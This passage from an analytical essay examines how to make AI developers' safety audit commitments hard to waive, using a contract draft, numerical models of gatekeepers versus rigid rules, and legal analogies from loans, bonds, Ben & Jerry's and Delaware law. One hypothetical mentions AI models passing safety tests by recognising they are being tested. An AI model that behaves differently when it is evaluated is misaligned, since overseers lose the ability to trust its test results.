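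5. **Waiver and amendment.** No change to this contract, including this paragraph, takes effect until both holders consent in writing and 30 days have passed since they published their reasons. Neither holder, nor anyone connected with it, may receive anything of value for consenting.

Suppose a rival is about to launch and the developer decides to skip the audit. The evaluator warns the charity, which goes to court the next day. The judge only has to check whether the auditor has issued a certificate, so a nuisance suit against a developer with a certificate should fail quickly.

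The limit on security matters because courts usually require a plaintiff seeking a temporary order to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. A three-month delay would cost this developer $100 million, and few charities could risk that much. A judge might still require a larger sum than the contract allows. Judges also have some discretion over whether to grant an order, though they are more willing to do so when money could not repair the harm.

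If the developer publishes the model's weights without notice, the holders will be too late to stop it, so the draft also lets the court take the developer's profit from the breach. This avoids setting a sum in advance that might count as a penalty. The money goes to the state so that the charity has no reason to hope for a breach. Courts seldom grant this remedy for a broken contract, but in 2015 the Supreme Court made Nebraska give up $1.8 million after it recklessly took more water than its agreement with Kansas allowed. If the developer thought a court had a 70% chance of taking its $100 million gain, it would still expect to keep $30 million on average. The draft therefore depends mainly on the evaluator's warning.

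The developer could instead ask for a waiver, but both the charity and the attorney general would have to agree, and a waiver granted in a secret letter would have no effect. If the charity would give way under pressure 10% of the time and the attorney general 20% of the time, and their decisions were independent, both would give way only 2% of the time. But the same pressure could reach both. For example, a federal government that wanted the model early could threaten the charity's tax exemption and the state's funding in the same week.

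## What does it cost to make a commitment impossible to change?

The draft clause makes an audit promise very hard to drop, which is a problem if the audit turns out to be a mistake. Suppose the contract lists twenty tests, and a year later researchers show that models can pass most of them by recognising that they are being tested. The developer proposes better tests, but the charity's board is divided and the attorney general's office is busy with an election, so the old tests stay in force. Each new model is then delayed three months by an audit that provides little useful information.

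Safety rules for AI are likely to need correcting. People who set a capability threshold are guessing about models that don't exist yet, and later evidence may show that they set it too low or measured the wrong thing. Rivals may also not make the same commitment, as Anthropic argued when it revised its policy in 2026, so a delay may do little more than send customers to a less careful company. A rigid rule can also delay a fix. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in a released model, the audit rule would hold up the corrected version too.

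### When a rigid rule is better than a flexible one

Suppose the audit rule is right with probability 0.6. If it is right, keeping it saves $200 million, counting everyone the model affects. If it is wrong, keeping it costs $150 million. A rule that the developer can freely waive is worth 0 if the developer always waives it. A rigid rule, which nobody can waive, is worth (in millions)

0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 150 = 60.

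Now suppose a gatekeeper, such as the charity in the draft clause, decides whether the developer may drop the rule. It blocks 80% of bad changes, meaning attempts to drop the rule when it is right, and allows 70% of good ones. The rule is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 200 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 150 = 96 − 18 = 78.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the rule is right, *S* what it then saves, and *C* what it costs when it is wrong. If the gatekeeper blocks a share *b* of bad changes and allows a share *a* of good ones, it does better than a rigid rule when

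(1 − *p*) × *a* × *C* > *p* × (1 − *b*) × *S*.

The left side (42) is what the gatekeeper gains by releasing the developer from mistaken rules, and the right side (24) is what it loses by giving up sound ones. Each row below changes one number and keeps the others the same.

| Case | Freely waivable | Rigid | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0 | 60 | 78 |
| Rule is right with probability 0.9 | 0 | 165 | 139.5 |
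| Rule is right with probability 0.4 | 0 | −10 | 37 |
| Rule saves 2,000 when right | 0 | 1,140 | 942 |
| Rule costs 600 when wrong | 0 | −120 | 24 |
| Gatekeeper blocks only 40% of bad changes | 0 | 60 | 30 |

With the original savings and costs, the gatekeeper is best if the rule's chance of being right is between about 22% and 72%. Above that range the rigid rule is best, and below it the developer should be free to waive the rule. The gatekeeper must also block more than 65% of bad changes to do better than the rigid rule.

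The case for rigidity is strongest when a mistaken waiver could cause a catastrophe. If keeping a sound rule saves 2,000, a gatekeeper that wrongly waives it one time in five loses more than it gains by correcting mistakes. But people rarely know *p* or *S* well for a catastrophe that has never happened.

The value of 0 for a freely waivable rule is also too low for some companies. Suppose a developer always drops the rule when it is wrong, but cares enough about its reputation to keep it half the time when it is right. The rule is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 = 60, the same as a rigid one.

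### How much discretion to leave

A rule can also take away a developer's worst options and leave it to choose among the rest. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out how much choice to leave someone who will later have better information but also be tempted to misuse that choice. Their main example is a saver who expects to overspend next year but may also have a good reason to spend more. A contract could list which reasons count if an outsider could verify them, but only the saver will know whether one applies.

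A developer's founders have a similar problem when they write rules for a later board. Suppose the board will have six months to divide between improving a model, *c*, and testing it, *k*. Let *θ* be how urgent the improvements turn out to be, which only the board will know. The founders want to maximise *θ* ln *c* + ln *k*. The board will maximise *θ* ln *c* + *β* ln *k*, where *β* is below 1 because the board cares less about testing than the founders do. (The logarithms mean that each extra month on either task adds less than the one before.)

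The founders would like 6/(*θ* + 1) months of testing, while an unrestricted board would choose 6*β*/(*θ* + *β*). If urgency, *θ*, ranges from 0.5 to 2, the founders want four months of testing in the calmest case and two in the most urgent. A board with a *β* of 0.8 would choose 3.7 months in the calmest case and 1.7 in the most urgent.

Amador and colleagues prove that when urgency has an upper limit, the best restriction always includes a minimum. The reason is clearest in an extreme case, such as a board that wants to test for only 1.7 months. That is less than the founders would accept even in the most urgent case possible, so no honest reason could support the request.

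If every level of urgency in the range is equally likely, the best minimum in this example is 2.25 months. The founders require slightly too much testing in a true emergency because the board would otherwise treat lesser emergencies the same way. The board can still choose more than the minimum, and would in five cases out of nine. With a *β* of 0.5, the minimum rises to about 2.6 months, and the board would choose more in only one case out of nine. At 0.4 or below, the best rule fixes testing at about 2.7 months and leaves the board no choice. How rigid the rule should be depends on how much the founders distrust the board.

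A minimum alone is not always enough. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (2013) corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", which means deliberately wasting something. For example, the founders might let the board shorten testing only if it also gave up some development time. This would discourage a board from shortening testing merely because it was impatient.

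The founders also have to know how urgent a release could ever be. Amador and colleagues note that if urgency has no upper limit, complete freedom can be the best arrangement. Someone writing a safety rule for AI in 2026 can't be sure what the most extreme case in 2030 will be, so even a well-chosen minimum may need an exception for emergencies.

### Do people want contracts they cannot change?

*The Demand for Immutable Contracts* (Davis, 2006) describes several reasons to want a contract that nobody can change. A software developer agrees in March to build a retailer's website by September, then threatens in August to stop unless the retailer pays more. The threat may be a bluff, but by then the retailer has no time to find someone else. If nobody could change the price, the developer would gain nothing by bluffing, or by offering an unrealistically low price to win the work. An AI company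 could do the same with safety terms. It could promise a government strict audits to win a contract, then ask to relax them once the government depended on its model.

Yet Davis found no reported case in which anyone had asked an English or American court to enforce a plain ban on changes in a two-party contract. He suggests several explanations. It is hard to describe in advance which changes a contract should allow, such as those made in an "unusually severe" downturn. Asking for an unchangeable contract can reveal a weak bargaining position. A ban also may not work, because the parties can disguise a change as a separate deal, perhaps through an intermediary.

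Davis also describes a way to discourage changes without banning them. The parties agree that if they modify the contract, the benefits will go to a trust with thousands of beneficiaries, who would be much harder to buy off than a single charity. The device uses familiar legal tools, but Davis found no sign that anyone had used it for this purpose. He concludes that few contracting parties would gain much from an unchangeable contract.

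That conclusion is reasonable for a retailer and a web developer, who bear most of the consequences of changing their contract, but it applies less well to safety commitments. If a rigid term benefits outsiders but burdens insiders, insiders will seldom ask for it, however valuable it would be overall.

Companies and their lenders often change their contracts. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 credit agreements that American public companies had made between 1996 and 2005. The parties changed the amount, interest rate or length of 75% of the loans before they were due, and of 96% of the loans longer than three years. The changes were large, averaging 43% of the original amount and 64% of the original length. Fewer than 18% involved a default or a broken covenant. Most happened because the parties had learned something new about the borrower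 or the economy. Roberts, in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, finds that the typical bank loan changes five times, or about once every nine months.

These changes may also be good for borrowers. According to *Long-run Performance of Debt Renegotiations*, companies that renegotiated had stock returns 13% higher over the next three years than similar companies that didn't. But lenders may be more willing to help companies they expect to do well, and stock returns don't measure effects on outsiders.

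Giving a promise many holders may do little to protect it from change. Changes to a loan's amount, rate or length often need every lender's consent, yet Roberts and Sufi found that the number of lenders had little to do with whether the parties renegotiated. A few banks that regularly do business with each other can evidently agree unanimously. Requiring several consents probably protects a promise better when the holders are strangers or have different aims.

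### What happens when every bondholder has a veto?

Bonds have many more holders than bank loans, and Congress has made their payment terms unusually hard to change. Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a company that has sold bonds to the American public generally cannot cut or postpone what it owes a bondholder without that bondholder's consent, even if 99% of the others agree. Holders of 75% of the bonds can sometimes postpone interest for up to three years. Congress wanted to stop insiders from buying up bonds and using their votes to impose bad terms on small investors. The same danger exists for a safety commitment with many holders if a majority of them can vote to change it.

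The veto also lets a minority of bondholders block a change that would help everyone. Suppose a company owes 10 to each of 100 bondholders. It is worth 700 if it keeps operating and 400 if it collapses. If everyone accepted 6, the company would survive and each bondholder would get 6 instead of 4. But a bondholder who refuses is still owed the full 10. The company can afford up to 25 holdouts, since 75 × 6 + 25 × 10 = 700. Every bondholder would like to be one of those 25, but the plan fails if 26 refuse.

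In bankruptcy, a judge can impose a plan on bondholders who object if enough of the others vote for it, which provides a way out of an otherwise rigid term. Davis points out that countries have no similar procedure. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, holders of about 93% of its bonds accepted much less than it had promised them. Some of the others sued for full payment, and the dispute lasted until 2016.

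Companies have also found ways around the veto. Education Management Corporation moved its assets to a new subsidiary, and bondholders who accepted its offer received claims on that subsidiary. Holdouts would keep their old bonds with the promised payments unchanged, but the company that owed those payments would own almost nothing. In 2017, a federal appeals court allowed this by two votes to one, because nobody had altered the holdouts' legal right to payment. An AI developer could similarly leave its audit promise unchanged and move its models to an affiliate that had promised nothing, so the draft clause covers affiliates.

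### The guardians of Ben & Jerry's

A guardian with a firm veto may also use it badly. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that mission guardians whom investors cannot remove may do too much as well as too little. Their main evidence comes from the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would hold nine of the eleven board seats and choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board looked after the company's social mission and its brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand's integrity. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

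In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's board decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in territory Israel held beyond its 1967 borders. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the board and Unilever ended up in court. According to Gioino, Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the following months. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the board hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what it wanted.

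The losses are hard to attribute to the board alone. Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, after it tried to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business for £50 billion. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

The directors' veto could also have been too weak rather than too strong, since Unilever found a way to act without them and they failed to stop the sales. Their mandate was also broad and disputed. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott had nothing to do with the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability and growth hormones in milk. A guardian that can only check whether an auditor has issued a certificate has less room to pursue a cause of its own.

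Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, after which several safety-minded researchers left to start rival companies. This is weaker evidence because the law firm found that safety was not the reason for his dismissal. They do not claim that such guardians always fail, and two cases would not be enough to show that.

Fried and Reiter think an investor override reduces the danger. Anthropic's stockholders held one before the company went public, and Fried and Reiter expected it to deter the trustees from going too far. Fried told Gioino that guardians "don't want to be thrown out". Guardians could still push the company towards safety, but they would back off before investors revolted. Investors may also be more willing to finance a company with a guardian if they know they can remove the guardian, so a company may need an override to have a guardian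 at all.

An override lets the people whom the guardian is supposed to restrain remove the restraint. The threat of removal deters an expensive but necessary delay as much as it deters a foolish boycott. In the running example, investors share the $100 million gain from early release whether or not the audit was needed, so their votes are weak evidence of whether it was. If investors would block only 10% of bad changes to the audit rule and allow 90% of good ones, then with the original numbers the rule would be worth 12 − 6 = 6, barely more than one the developer can freely waive.

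Fried and Reiter partly concede this, writing that an override reduces the guardians' power to achieve their mission and makes it more likely that they will do too little. It would help to let a court or an attorney general remove a guardian that had gone beyond its mandate, while giving investors no vote on whether it had been too strict within that mandate.

### Rules between free change and none

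*Empty Promises* (Bar-Gill and Davis, 2010) criticises consumer contracts in which sellers reserve the power to change the terms. Published policies that a company can rewrite alone are similar. Bar-Gill and Davis think the law should make good changes easy and prevent bad ones. Amendment rules have the same aim, but each kind stops only some bad changes.

| Amendment rule | Pressure it resists | Where it fails |
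|---|---|---|
| Delay before a change takes effect | A sudden rival launch or a funding crisis | Pressure that lasts longer than the delay |
| Public notice in advance | Quiet deals among insiders | Outsiders who object but have no power |
| Rising supermajority | A small group seeking control | Voters who all gain from the change |
| Outside consent | Shared interests among insiders | A captured or badly informed outsider |
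| Expiry date | Outdated rules that nobody gets round to changing | Commercial pressure near the expiry date |
| Changes may only tighten | Gradual loosening | Rules that were too strict to begin with |

A delay works by making the change useless for the purpose that prompted it. If loosening the audit rule takes six months, the developer can't use the change to gain three months on a rival that is about to launch. If the rule is wrong, it harms the public for only six more months. The developer can defeat the delay by loosening the rule early, before it has a particular model in mind, though it would then have to explain the change without citing an emergency. A stricter version would apply a looser rule only to models whose training began after the change.

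Davis describes a similar closed period in professional basketball. The American league's 1999 agreement with its players barred players and teams from renegotiating contracts between 1 March and 30 June, when the season was ending. Much of the agreement seems designed to protect the league's salary caps, but Davis finds the closed period hard to explain without some concern about incentives. A developer could likewise bar itself from loosening its safety commitments in the months before a planned release, when it would be most tempted to do so.

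Public notice of a change and the reasons for it helps most when it comes well before the change takes effect, because critics then have time to challenge a weak explanation.

A supermajority requirement that rises over time, like the one Anthropic designed for its trust, suits a new arrangement, but it protects a commitment only if the voters disagree. If investors who gain from early release hold 90% of the votes, they can meet an 85% threshold as easily as a 51% one.

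Outside consent is the only rule in the table under which someone with different interests judges whether the change is a good one. In baseball, the players' union does this. It refuses to let a player accept a contract change that gives him no benefit, even if he wants it, because owners could otherwise press players into taking less. In 2003 it blocked a pay cut that Alex Rodriguez had been willing to accept to join the Boston Red Sox. The decision was hard on Rodriguez, but the union was protecting players with less bargaining power than he had.

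A rule with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it, whereas a permanent rule stays in force if nobody can agree on a change. An expiry date is useful for a threshold that will soon be obsolete, but it gives the developer a reason to delay a release. If the audit rule expires on 1 January and a model is ready in November, the developer can skip the three-month audit by waiting two months. The rule should therefore cover every model that the developer finishes before the expiry date, even if it releases the model later.

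A rule that may only become stricter protects against a series of small concessions, but it can discourage experiments. Suppose a new test is equally likely to bring the developer a gain of 40 a year or a loss of 50 a year. If the developer can drop a losing test after a year, it expects to lose 5 in the first year and gain 20 in each later year. If it can never drop the test, it expects to lose 5 every year, so it won't try it. A one-year trial period would solve this. The parties must also agree on what counts as stricter, which is hard when a new audit is longer but leaves out a test.

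American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a change that one party extracted by threatening not to perform, or that was unfair given events the parties had not expected. *Designing Contract Modification* recommends combining a duty of good faith with damages low enough that a party can credibly threaten to break a contract that no longer makes sense. Both approaches protect one party from the other, so they would not help when a developer and its investor both want to drop the audit and only outsiders lose.

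### Can today's board bind tomorrow's?

A Delaware company's board usually cannot bind later boards just by adopting a policy. In *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998), directors facing a hostile takeover had adopted a defence that newly elected directors could not remove for six months if doing so would help the bidder who had backed them. The Delaware Supreme Court struck it down because it took away part of the new board's authority, and state law requires such limits to be in the charter. If Anthropic's board added a sentence to the Responsible Scaling Policy barring later boards from weakening it, that sentence would probably have no legal effect.

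A charter can do more, because Delaware lets it require a larger vote than usual for particular decisions. If the charter requires 80% of the votes to weaken the audit rule, removing that requirement also takes 80%. Courts require clear wording because these terms let a minority defeat the majority. A developer could also issue a charity a special class of stock with a vote on changes to the audit rule.

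Contracts with outsiders bind later boards too, as a ten-year lease does. A contract that restricts the board's central decisions is less certain to bind them. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down much of one such agreement, and the state's legislature then passed a law that lets a company promise its stockholders not to take certain actions, or not to take them without another person's consent. A charity that owned a share could apparently sign such a contract. But the contract can't override the company's charter, and directors still owe their usual duties when they sign it and carry it out.

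The wording also has to cover indirect changes. Delaware courts have held that stockholders with a veto over charter amendments do not necessarily have one over a merger that eliminates the charter. In a 1998 case, preferred stockholders could block such a merger because their veto covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A charity with a veto over the audit rule would need similar wording.
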